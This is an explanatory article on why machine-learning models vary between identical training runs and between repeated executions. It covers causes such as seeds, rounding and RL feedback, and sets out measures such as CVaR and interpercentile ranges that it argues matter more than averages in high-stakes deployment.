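# Run-to-run instability of learning systems in high-stakes uses, and the safeguards needed before deployment

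## What run-to-run instability is and why averages hide it

Run-to-run instability is the tendency of a machine-learning system to give different results when nobody has deliberately changed anything. An engineer can train a model twice with the same data, code and settings and get one model that works well and another that works badly. A finished model can also complete a task in the morning and fail at the identical task in the afternoon. This is a nuisance in a film recommender, but it can injure or ruin someone when the system controls a ventilator, drives a vehicle or approves payments. Quality is usually measured by an average score over many trials, which gives little warning of this instability.

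A *run* is one complete execution, either of training, which produces a model, or of a trained system on a task. The two need separate treatment because the remedies for instability differ.

### How training works and where chance enters

A model is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The weights usually start out random, so the model's first outputs are worthless. The training program takes a small batch of examples, compares the model's outputs with the right answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this thousands or millions of times, using the next batch each time.

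The starting weights and the order of the training examples are both chosen at random. Computers make these choices with a pseudo-random number generator, which turns one number, the random seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. A new seed changes the starting weights and the order, so the many small corrections made during training lead to a different final model. Some methods also add random noise at every step.

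A change in either the starting weights or the data order is enough to make training runs differ. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports a 2025 experiment with small language models, five for each condition. The final error had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 0.0076 when only the starting weights differed, 0.0072 when only the data order differed, and 0.0082 when both differed. Whether spreads this small matter depends on the size of the differences that people base decisions on. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares repeating a training run to measuring one object twice, to learn the ruler's precision, before claiming that two objects differ in length. In that project, the variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote.

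Chance has more influence on reinforcement learning (RL) than on supervised learning, where a system learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. An RL system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It observes a situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Its actions determine what data it sees next, so an agent that happens to find a reward early can practise what earned it, while an identically configured agent may never find it. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same algorithm 100 times, each with a different seed, to swing a simulated pendulum upright. About 30% of the runs failed, while none of their supervised learning runs failed in this way.

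### Training variation, execution variation and drift

Training variation is the difference between models trained by the same method with the same settings. Suppose a phone maker trains a voice recogniser twice on the same recordings. Only one of the two resulting models understands a customer's elderly father, although both make about as many mistakes overall. The safeguard is to test the exact model that will be released, rather than rely on good results from the other model or from the method in general.

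Execution variation occurs when one trained system produces different results on repeated attempts at the same task. For example, a customer asks a shop's chat assistant how long she has to return a pair of shoes and reads "30 days". An hour later, her husband types the same question and reads "14 days". A single successful test therefore proves little, so testers have to repeat each task. Once the system is in use, a person or an automated check has to review its results before they take effect.

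Drift is change in a deployed system's performance over time, caused by changes in the world, the inputs or the system's software. For example, a spam filter that caught nearly all spam in spring might miss more in autumn because senders have changed their wording. Tests before release cannot establish how well a system will perform months later, so operators need to monitor it in use, test it repeatedly, and have a fallback if performance drops.

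People often mistake evidence about one of these for evidence about another. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 copies of an image generator that differed only in their seeds, and drew ten sets of pictures from each copy. They scored every set by its statistical distance from real photographs. Retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new pictures from a fixed copy did. Yet researchers commonly report an error bar from repeated draws on one trained model, and even ten times as many draws would not show how a retrained model would score.

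Results can still vary between runs after engineers switch off the deliberate randomness in a system's outputs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each task five times to agents built on 15 language models, where an agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. They removed random sampling wherever the provider allowed it, but agents often solved a task on some runs and failed it on others. The paper also recommends retesting over time because databases move, data formats change and suppliers update their tools.

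### Two methods with the same average

Three quantities are enough to show what an average leaves out. The mean is the sum of the results divided by their number. A percentile marks a position in the sorted results: 5% of them lie at or below the 5th percentile, and half lie at or below the 50th, the median. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst given share of cases, for example the worst 10%. It comes from finance, and Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, made it part of a set of reliability metrics for RL. For a share α and a result X, where higher is better, they write it as

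CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)],

where VaR_α(X) is the α-quantile: the 10th percentile if α is 0.1. E stands for the mean, here over only those results that lie at or below that quantile. When many results share one value, the formula can take in too many cases, and the calculation should use only as many as fill the share.

Two hypothetical training methods produce models that are scored out of 100. Method A's models always score between 78 and 82, spread evenly across that range. Method B's models score 88 in nine runs out of ten and 8 in the tenth.

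| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 8 = 80 |
| Median | 80 | 88 |
| 5th percentile | 78.2 | 8 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 78.2 | 8 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 78.4 | (8 + 88) / 2 = 48 |

A and B do equally well on the mean, and B looks clearly better on the median. B's failures are visible only at the lower end of the results. The worst tenth of A's models score between 78 and 78.4, with an average of 78.2, while the worst tenth of B's models all fail.

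In practice the problem is often worse, because few teams train enough models to see the failure. A team that trains three models with method B has a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of seeing no failures. If it sees none, it would report a mean of 88 and conclude that B beats A by eight points.

Method B is exaggerated, but real results can follow a similar pattern. In the pendulum experiment, the runs formed two clusters, one of successes and one near zero. Chan and colleagues describe two-cluster results as common in RL training.

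Averages conceal execution variation too. Two agents could each attempt ten tasks ten times and succeed in 50 of the 100 attempts. A steady agent would solve the same five tasks every time and never solve the other five, while an erratic agent would solve each task in five of its ten attempts. An operator can avoid giving the steady agent the five tasks it fails, but can't prevent the erratic agent's failures by choosing its tasks. This is why *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves in every repetition, in some, and in none.

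### When nobody receives the average

The mean is a good guide for some uses. A firm that places a million small advertisements, each with a trivial gain or loss, ends up close to the average and can sensibly prefer whatever raises it. *R2L* (2025) explains that in control theory, a risk-sensitive method optimises some measure of risk over the whole range of outcomes, whereas the ordinary approach optimises only the mean. By extension, a use is risk-sensitive when the mean is the wrong thing to optimise, which happens when losses are severe, irreversible or uneven.

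The number of deployed models also matters. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, describe the usual situation, in which a practitioner may train many models the same way but has to deploy only one. A hospital that buys a model made with method B gets an 88 or an 8, never the average of 80. If ten hospitals each buy a separately trained model, the most likely outcome is that exactly one of them gets the 8. The loss is uneven because the good results at the other nine do nothing for that hospital's patients.

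Averages can also hide how the risk of an irreversible loss builds up over repeated trials. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where someone has a 1% chance of destroying the robot on each trip. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip (0.99 × 90) and the safe one 80, so an agent that maximises the average reward per trip goes through the crowd.

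But a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries. The chance that a robot on the direct route survives 100 trips is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Its expected total over its whole life is 8,910 points, while the total for the safe route keeps growing by 80 a trip. The safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip on. The figure of 89 was correct for one trip by an intact robot, but not as a forecast of what one robot would bring in over its life.

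Losses that compound can have this effect even when none of them is total. Baumann and colleagues also discuss a game in which a player stakes everything on a fair coin each round and either gains 50% or loses 40%. The mean grows by 5% a round, but after two rounds three of the four equally likely outcomes leave the player with less than the starting sum (90%, 90% and 36% of it). Only the fourth outcome, two wins in a row, raises the mean above the starting sum, by leaving the player with 225% of it. In their experiment, a standard RL algorithm trained on this game also learned to play in a way that lost money over time.

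Severity is the most obvious of the conditions and perhaps the easiest for an average to hide. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score high. They add that how reliable a system must be depends on human oversight. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to a person who checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

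### Variation that a test can screen out, and variation that it cannot

Method B can still be the better choice if an ordinary test before release shows which models score 8. The engineer discards those, trains again, and releases only models that score 88. This takes an average of 1.1 training runs per release (1 / 0.9), and the result is better than anything method A can offer. But suppose all of B's models score 88 in the test, and one in ten scores 8 only once it is in use. The engineer then releases a bad model one time in ten, without knowing which one it is. The spread between runs is the same in both cases, so the danger depends on whether bad runs can be recognised in advance.

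This hidden variation can be very large. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the seed. The networks' ordinary accuracy was nearly identical, with a mean of 99.5% and a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change to an image below a set size can alter the network's answer. It found a proof for 54% of the images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points. A missing proof does not mean that a network would fail in use, and ten networks is a small sample. Still, accuracy would not have helped anyone choose a robust network from these ten. Researchers use the term underspecification for the wider problem that training and ordinary testing do not determine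 which of many differently behaving models results.

A better release test can catch variation that would otherwise stay hidden, and adding the verifier to the test would do so here, up to a point. Le and Cao also trained networks to spot frost in pictures of Mars, and checked whether those that did well on one half of the images did well on the other half. The correlation was as low as 0.31, so a seed that did well on one set of images could not be relied on to do well on another. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found the same problem with plain accuracy. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of a test set were only 0.02% better than average on the other half. It is sound practice to discard a model that scores 8 when other runs score 88, but choosing the top scorer among nearly equal models mostly rewards luck.

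When a system keeps learning in use, screening fails for a more basic reason: the model changes after the engineers have tested it. Tanaka and Mahmood give this as a main reason to worry more about online RL than about supervised learning. Supervised training usually takes place offline, so its bad results can stay in the laboratory, whereas a bad training run in a deployed RL agent affects the people around it.

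This distinction sets the order of work. Engineers first find the causes of the variation, because a cause they can remove needs no further safeguard. They then measure the remaining variation over enough runs to observe rare failures, and judge how the bad runs would affect people. That judgement determines how far they have to reduce the variation and how strict the release test must be. The test screens out the failures it can detect, and monitoring during use has to catch the rest. A fallback must be ready before the first day of operation so that the system can switch to it when monitoring raises an alarm.

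## Why identical training runs produce different models

Two training runs with the same settings produce different models because training amplifies the effects of small random choices. This amplification often matters more than which random choice started it, which limits what engineers can gain by removing a single source of randomness.

### Where the chance comes from

Training an image model involves random starting weights, a random order of examples and, usually, augmentation, which randomly flips, shifts or partly masks each picture so that the model does not come to depend on the exact framing. Reinforcement learning adds the random actions an agent takes to explore, and often random events in its environment.

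Hardware arithmetic can add variation even after an engineer has fixed every random number. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and a further 0.4 still leaves 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small units and may combine the parts in whatever order they finish. Real machines keep about seven digits in the usual 32-bit format, so the discrepancy is minute, but it can appear in the very first training step. (The same rounding can also change the answers of a finished model.)

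Researchers have disagreed about which source of randomness matters most. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan's 2023 study, cites conflicting findings. One group found that fixing the starting weights made different runs' predictions more alike, while fixing the data order had no effect. Another found that data order had a larger effect than the starting weights.

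In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a model, then trained it again with every source of randomness held fixed. The only difference was that they changed the last binary digit of one randomly chosen weight in the first layer, which is about one part in ten million of the weight's value. This produced roughly as much variation in performance as any other source did, both in an image classifier and in a language model. Any change to the weights, however small, can therefore cause about the full amount of variation. Jordan repeated the experiment and confirmed the result, although it depended on the length of training.

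### How training enlarges a small difference

A model with a single weight w is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose its error is

L(w) = (w² − 1)² / 4,

which is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1, with a hump between them at w = 0. Each training step subtracts 0.1 times the slope, w³ − w, so the new weight is 1.1w − 0.1w³. One run starts at 0.001 and another at −0.001. Near zero the cubed term is negligible, and every step moves each weight 10% further from zero, in opposite directions. After 100 steps the two weights are within 1% of +1 and −1. Both models have almost no error, and they have nothing else in common.

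The same difference, which would grow near the hump, does little harm late in training, when both runs are in the valley. If both are close to 1 and differ by 0.002, each step shrinks the gap by about 20%, and only about a tenth of it remains after ten steps.

Real networks have millions of weights or more, so nobody can draw their valleys. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested for them with a procedure called spawn-and-perturb:

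1. Choose the starting weights, either at random or from a model that has already had some training.
2. Train the network up to a chosen moment.
3. Make two copies and add a small disturbance to the weights of one.
4. Train both copies to the end with identical batches, augmentation and arithmetic.
5. Measure how far apart the two finished networks are.

In this experiment, the two copies differ only by a single disturbance. Earlier versions gave them different batches after the split, which mixed the effect of ongoing noise with the sensitivity of training itself.

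The main measure in the last step is the loss barrier. It asks whether two networks lie in the same valley. An engineer blends their weights in every proportion α from 0 to 1 and records how far the error of the blend rises above the blended error of the two originals:

barrier = max over α of [ L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) ],

where θ and θ′ are the two sets of weights. For the one-weight models at +1 and −1, the halfway blend is 0, its error is 0.25 and the originals have none, so the barrier is 0.25. Two models that both ended near +1 would have a barrier of practically zero.

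Kwok and colleagues ran the experiment on ResNet-20, a small image network, with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. At the start of training, disturbing the weights by 0.01% of their starting scale, or changing just one weight, was enough to produce a large barrier. The same disturbances had much less effect only 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large disturbances, about 10% of the starting scale, produced any barrier.

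Two copies of a network can also compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so a barrier between them doesn't by itself show that they learned different functions. Kwok and colleagues therefore rearranged the units of one copy to match the other as closely as possible. The barriers remained, so the copies had probably learned different functions, though a better matching method might find an alignment that lowers the barriers.

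In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, a separate group, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), found the same early window using even smaller disturbances, of size 0.0000001. In VGG-16, another image network, disturbances before about step 2,500 led to high barriers and to networks that disagreed about test pictures, while later ones had far less effect. In ResNet-20, this change came somewhere between steps 100 and 500.

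A high barrier means that two models differ, but it doesn't measure the quality of either. Kwok and colleagues trained their networks long enough to reach similar accuracy. They also found that the distance between copies did not grow exponentially, whereas in the one-weight example it does at first. The comparison with chaotic weather in their title is therefore loose.

Some settings reduce the sensitivity. Training was more stable when learning-rate warm-up, which starts with tiny steps and gradually lengthens them, took up 20% of the training time instead of 2%. Larger batches also helped, and the most stable variant was a wider network with fewer layers and a similar number of weights. Adam, a popular method for choosing step sizes, made training less stable, as did weight decay, which keeps pulling weights towards zero. Even the wide network with the long warm-up had barriers after a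 disturbance at the start.

Starting from a pre-trained model usually makes further training (fine-tuning) much more stable, but more pre-training does not always increase stability. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the BERT language model that had been pre-trained for 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two tasks that ask whether one sentence answers or follows from another, the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers. Longer pre-training could also reduce stability in OLMo, a larger language model that they fine-tuned on mathematics problems. They suspect that the model fits its pre-training data too closely and becomes brittle, but they did not test this. A team that moves to a base model with more pre-training should measure the variation again.

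### What reinforcement learning adds

Two supervised runs that drift apart still learn from the same examples, but in reinforcement learning (RL), an agent's actions affect the data it trains on. A small difference in weights leads two RL agents to take different actions, which lead to different situations. The agents then train on different data, which drives their weights further apart.

The targets of learning also move. In many RL methods, a network called the critic estimates the total future reward of taking action a in situation s, written Q(s, a). Nobody supplies the right answer, so the program trains the critic to reduce

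( Q(s_t, a_t) − [ r_t + γ Q̂(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) ] )²,

where r_t is the reward just received, γ discounts later rewards, and Q̂ is an estimate for the next situation from a slowly updated copy of the same critic. Estimates train on other estimates. Suppose the critic values a worthless situation at 10, with γ at 0.99 and no rewards nearby. The situation before it then gets a target of 9.9 and the one before that about 9.8, so the error spreads backwards through everything that leads there.

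Luck matters most when rewards are sparse, meaning that nearly all actions earn nothing. Suppose an agent must choose "right" ten times in a row to reach the only reward, and it starts by choosing left or right at random. Its chance of success in one attempt is 1 in 1,024. After 1,000 attempts each, about 38% of identically configured agents will have never seen a reward and will have nothing to learn from. Agents that do find a reward may still fail. *The problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) showed that a widely used algorithm can get stuck at a poor solution in a very simple control problem with sparse rewards.

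In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) examined individual failed runs. They used an algorithm with a critic and an actor, the network that picks the actions, and trained it 40 times on each of five simulated tasks. In one task, a two-legged figure had to learn to walk from camera images. Most runs succeeded, but a few made no progress.

In one failed run, the problem began in the last stage of the actor, which computes a number for each joint and uses the tanh function to squeeze it into the range from −1 to 1, the limits of the force a joint can exert. The numbers going into tanh were far too large, so nearly every joint pushed at full force. This also blocked learning, because corrections from the critic reach the actor's weights through the slope of tanh. The slope is 0.79 at an input of 0.5 but about 0.0002 at 5, which makes the correction more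 than 4,000 times weaker. The actor barely changed, so the figure kept flailing and the critic kept learning from those movements. All the runs seem to have started in this state, and most got out of it, but this one was still in it when training ended.

The evidence suggests that bad starting conditions did not cause the variation between runs. Bjorck and colleagues trained pairs of runs with the same starting weights and the same initial experience, and let everything else vary. If some starts led to failure, the two runs in a pair should have tended to succeed or fail together, but the correlation between their scores was close to zero on all five tasks. Giving the agent an image-processing stage that had already learned useful features barely reduced the variation. But normalisation in the actor, which kept the inputs to tanh small, cut the standard deviation on the walking task from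 350 points to 8. This is good evidence that large inputs to tanh were the cause.

Early luck is a weaker explanation than it first appears, at least for tasks with frequent rewards. It matters more when rewards are sparse. Four of the five tasks that still varied most after the repairs had sparse rewards. These results come from one algorithm on one family of simulated tasks, and other algorithms may fail for other reasons.

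RL researchers had noticed the problem a few years earlier, largely because of a simple demonstration by Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated cheetah run, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard test found the difference statistically significant (p = 0.0016, the probability of so large a difference if the groups did not really differ). Because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, the result shows that such a false comparison can happen but not how often. It was still troubling because, as Henderson and colleagues pointed out, some papers in the field averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best ones.

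### When the variation nearly disappears

Models with different weights can still be about equally good. For each of several training lengths, Jordan trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. After 64 passes through the data, accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures averaged 94.42%. Some runs exceeded 95%, but almost none of their advantage carried over to new pictures.

The reason lies in how the errors arise. One test picture got the right answer in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. If the two outcomes are unrelated, both should be right in 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%. A run therefore behaves like 10,000 separate tosses of biased coins. The totals vary between runs, although no network is really better than the others. If ε_i is the share of runs that get picture i wrong, and n is the number of pictures, this coin-tossing contributes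 a variance of

(1/n²) Σ ε_i (1 − ε_i).

For the 64-pass networks, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the measured value was 0.149. The estimated spread in real quality, meaning the accuracy each network would reach on an endless supply of similar pictures, is therefore √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points.

Jordan also found training methods for which the spread was real. The table compares two lengths of image training with two sizes of BERT, each fine-tuned 1,000 times to recognise sentences with the same meaning. All figures are standard deviations in percentage points.

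| Training | Spread on the test set | Estimated spread in real quality |
|---|---|---|
| Image network, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Image network, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Variation also returned when the test data differed from the training data. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the real spread was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan could not explain the difference. This is a problem for deployment because conditions in use often differ from those in the laboratory, and an ordinary test set would not reveal the extra variation.

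Small language models can be similarly steady. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared 50 pre-training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Final accuracy was consistent across seeds except in two of the ten largest models, where the error suddenly spiked during training. That failure rate is not negligible, and there were too few runs to tell whether it would rise or fall in bigger models.

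Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, trained a 111-million-weight language model with five seeds per setting. They also found very little variation, except when they kept the learning rate (the size of the training steps) constant at the highest value they tried. In that setting, the error sometimes spiked and the model did not fully recover.

A retrained model can be as accurate as the original on average and still give a different answer to the particular question someone depends on. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between models on individual multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If both models choose each of four options equally often, this means they give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

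Overall accuracy is nearly the same from run to run when a supervised model trains for long enough at a moderate learning rate, has plenty of data, and is tested on cases like those it was trained on. It can vary a great deal when training is short, the learning rate is too high, labelled data is scarce, test cases differ from training cases, or the method is reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024), a review of 415 papers, cites methods for adapting a model from a handful of examples in which the choice of examples made a difference of up to 90% between the best and worst performance.

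### Finding out which source is responsible

Most of those 415 papers, 254 of them, acknowledge the effects of randomness without investigating them further. Pecher and colleagues argue that effective remedies depend on knowing where the variation comes from. The usual way to find out is to vary one source while holding the others fixed:

1. Give every source its own seed (starting weights, data order, augmentation and, in RL, exploration and the simulated world), and switch the hardware to repeatable arithmetic if it allows this.
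2. Run the training twice with everything fixed. If the two models are not identical to the last digit, some source is still uncontrolled.
3. Vary one source over many runs, record the spread of the results, and do the same for each of the others.
4. Hold every source fixed and change only the last digit of one starting weight, a different weight in each run.
5. Vary everything together.

The fourth step matters because of Summers and Dinneen's result. Suppose a hospital group trains an X-ray classifier 20 times under each condition and tests it on pictures from a new clinic:

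| What varies between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Starting weights | 1.9 |
| Data order | 1.9 |
| Augmentation | 1.8 |
| Last digit of one weight | 1.8 |
| Everything | 2.0 |

Training enlarges any difference to about the same size, as the last-digit row shows, so fixing one source gains nothing. Engineers should instead make the training itself less sensitive, for example with a longer warm-up. A test of the starting weights alone would suggest that they cause 90% of the variance (1.9² / 2.0²), but the same calculation gives 90% for data order, so the shares add up to far more than 100%. If the last digit had produced only 0.2 points while data order still produced 1.9, data order would be a cause in its own right, perhaps because all the rare cases arrive together near the end of some runs.

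Bjorck and colleagues instead compared pairs of runs that shared one source of randomness and differed in the rest. This tests whether the shared source determines the result, whereas varying that source alone tests only whether it can change the result. The paired design is especially suited to reinforcement learning, because engineers cannot hold the training data fixed once two agents begin to act differently. With either design, engineers should repeat the experiment using other values for the fixed sources, since one set of starting weights may be unusually sensitive.

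### Why a fixed seed does not make a model good

With every source of randomness fixed, a training run yields the same model each time. This helps engineers find bugs and auditors rebuild models, but it has no effect on the model's quality. In the earlier example, Method B produced a model that scored 8 in one run out of ten, and repeating that run with the same seed would produce an 8 every time.

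A good seed is also good only for the exact data, hardware and software it was used with. Adding one patient record to the training data, changing the graphics card or updating the software can slightly alter the weights in the first few steps, when training is most sensitive, and the result is then a new random draw from the whole range of possible models. A team whose seed 42 produced a model that scored 88 should keep and release those weights, because when it retrains next month on new data, seed 42 will be no more likely than any other seed to produce an 88.

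## Measuring the spread between training runs

Training many times and comparing the results is the only direct way to find out how widely a method's models vary and how bad the worst of them are. This requires deciding what to vary, what to score, how many runs to do and how to summarise them.

### What to vary and what to score

Engineers should vary whatever will vary in real use and hold the rest fixed. If a hospital will retrain its model on the same records after each software update, changing the seeds is enough. If it will retrain every year on new patients, each run should also use a different sample of records. Chan and colleagues point out that runs can also differ in settings or code, when the aim is to learn how sensitive a method is to them. Spread over seeds and spread over settings are different quantities, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without a list of what varied.

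The score for each training run should match how people will use the system. Tanaka and Mahmood score a run by its average reward over the whole of training, which suits an agent that learns while in use, because its early mistakes also affect people. A firm that trains in simulation and deploys only the finished model should score that model.

Each score also contains execution variation, which inflates the apparent spread between training runs. Suppose a trained agent's reward varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging 25 attempts reduces that noise to 10/√25 = 2. If the averages of separately trained agents then have a standard deviation of 5, training accounts for √(5² − 2²), or about 4.6. With only one attempt per agent, the engineers would have measured a standard deviation of about 11, mostly due to execution variation rather than training.

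### Why the usual error bar does not measure spread

Most published results come with a standard error or a confidence interval for the mean. Both describe how precisely the researchers know the mean. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of runs, so it shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows.

Method B scores 88 in nine runs out of ten and 8 in the tenth, so its mean is 80 and its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 8² + 0.1 × 72²) = 24. The standard error of the mean is 8 after 9 runs, 2.4 after 100 and 0.8 after 900. After 900 runs, the error bar on a chart of the mean would be barely visible, but the method would still fail one time in ten.

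The standard deviation does not shrink in this way, but it can mislead when the results are lopsided or fall into clusters. For method B, the band of one standard deviation around the mean runs from 56 to 104, which includes scores above the maximum of 100 and leaves out every failure. With any two tight clusters, the band leaves out the lower one if it contains fewer than half of the runs. If failures score 0, successes score 1 and a share p of the runs fail, the band's lower edge is 1 − p − √(p(1 − p)), which is above zero whenever p is less than one half.

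Tanaka and Mahmood found a real case in the pendulum task, where the band did not cover the 30% of runs that failed. Those runs used PPO, a popular RL algorithm, and came from a larger experiment. They trained PPO and a second algorithm, SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, for 11,800 runs in total. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps and each SAC run 1 million. Some sets of 100 results formed a rough bell curve, some were skewed to one side and some had two clusters.

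They then applied the Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether a sample could plausibly come from a normal distribution, the bell curve for which the standard deviation works best. The test found significant evidence against normality in about 68% of the sets. With 100 runs, it also picks up mild departures that would hardly matter in practice, so not all of these sets are as far from normal as the pendulum results. But nobody can tell how far a set departs from normality from its mean and standard deviation alone.

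### The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile

As a replacement, Tanaka and Mahmood propose the min-max IPR-90, an interpercentile range that covers the central 90% of runs, expressed as a share of the task's whole scale:

min-max IPR-90 = 100% × (P95 − P5) / (M − m),

where P95 and P5 are the 95th and 5th percentiles of the runs' results, and M and m are the highest and lowest possible scores. Method A, whose results are spread evenly from 78 to 82, gets 81.8 − 78.2 = 3.6%. Method B gets 88 − 8 = 80%.

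Of the 59 tasks, 48 come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where scores run from 0 to 1,000 by design. For the other 11, the researchers set the range using the lowest and highest scores in their own experiments, so a new algorithm with a higher score would shrink all the existing percentages.

They chose 90% as a compromise. A wider range would depend on one or two extreme runs, while a narrower one would leave out failures that matter. They concede that the figure has no theoretical basis, and the range can still miss rare failures. If method B failed in 4% of its runs instead of 10%, its IPR-90 would drop from 80% to zero.

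The researchers used the measure to compare four algorithms on the Control Suite, again with 100 runs per task. The two additions, TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2, learn to predict how the simulated world will respond and use those predictions to plan.

| Algorithm | Training steps | Average IPR-90, all of training | Average IPR-90, last 100,000 steps | Tasks where even the 95th-percentile run scored below 200 |
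|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29.3% | 33.4% | 26 of 48 |
| SAC | 1 million | 19.9% | 25.3% | 24 of 48 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 12.0% | 10.5% | 17 of 48 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 18.2% | 17.5% | 19 of 48 |

The averages cover only 21 of the 48 tasks. The researchers excluded the other 27 because at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000. An algorithm that fails every time has almost no spread, so including those tasks would have made consistent failure look like stability. The exclusion is sensible, but the averages leave out more than half of the suite, including its hardest tasks. The order stayed the same when the researchers averaged each algorithm over all the tasks on which that algorithm passed 200, with 28% for PPO, 19% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 13% for TD-MPC.

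They suggest 5% as a reasonable value and conclude from TD-MPC's result that even modern methods vary too much for practical use. The 5% is the largest IPR-90 in their supervised experiments, which covered handwritten digits, small photographs and object detection. It therefore fairly describes ordinary supervised training on three tasks, but it has no connection to harm. A spread of 5% is too much if it includes runs that perform badly enough to hurt people, and a spread of 20% may be acceptable if the worst run is still good enough.

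The position of the range matters as well as its width. Over five Atari games, DQN and the newer algorithm Rainbow had similar spreads, with average IPR-90s of 17.4% and 14.3% respectively. But Rainbow's 5th percentile averaged 49% of the scale, while DQN's 95th percentile averaged only 28%, so a bad Rainbow run was typically better than a good DQN run.

The same caution applies to any attempt to reduce the spread, since a change that makes every run fail would also make the runs more alike. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore plot the change in IPR-90 against the change in the median. When they normalised the networks' internal values, PPO's spread narrowed or its overall performance rose, while SAC's spread mostly stayed the same or grew. A team that applies a remedy from one algorithm to another therefore has to measure the spread again.

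### Earlier measures and the questions they answer

An engineer may also want to know whether performance collapses during training, or whether a finished agent is erratic. Chan and colleagues provide measures of dispersion and risk for each case. They measure dispersion, how widely the results vary, with the interquartile range (IQR), the distance from the 25th to the 75th percentile. They measure risk, how bad the worst results are, with conditional value at risk (CVaR).

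| Where results vary | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Over time within a training run | IQR of the changes between successive evaluations | CVaR of those changes, and CVaR of the falls from the best score so far |
| Between training runs | IQR across runs | CVaR of the final scores |
| Between attempts by a finished agent | IQR across attempts | CVaR across attempts |

The two risk measures for a single training run detect different problems. If an agent's successive scores are 50, 70, 66, 61 and 64, its largest sudden drop is 5 points, but it falls 9 points in total from its peak of 70 to 61. Engineers who check only for sudden drops can miss a slow decline like this.

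A method can also do well on a measure of dispersion and badly on a measure of risk. Method B's IQR is zero, because its 25th and 75th percentiles are both 88, but its CVaR for the worst 10% is 8. The IQR can miss any failure that affects fewer than a quarter of the runs, so it should never appear without a risk measure.

In their own comparison, with 30 training runs per algorithm on each simulated movement task, SAC and an algorithm called TD3 had similar median performance. SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. Yet both did relatively poorly on the measures for finished agents, so a steady training process does not guarantee a steady product. (For tasks that an agent either completes or fails, pass^k measures that last kind of reliability more directly.)

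In their 2021 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues address a different problem: how to tell which algorithm is better across many tasks when each has had only three to ten runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small subsets of the runs to see what a typical study might have reported. The median score varied so much between subsets that a reliable estimate needed about 50 to 100 runs.

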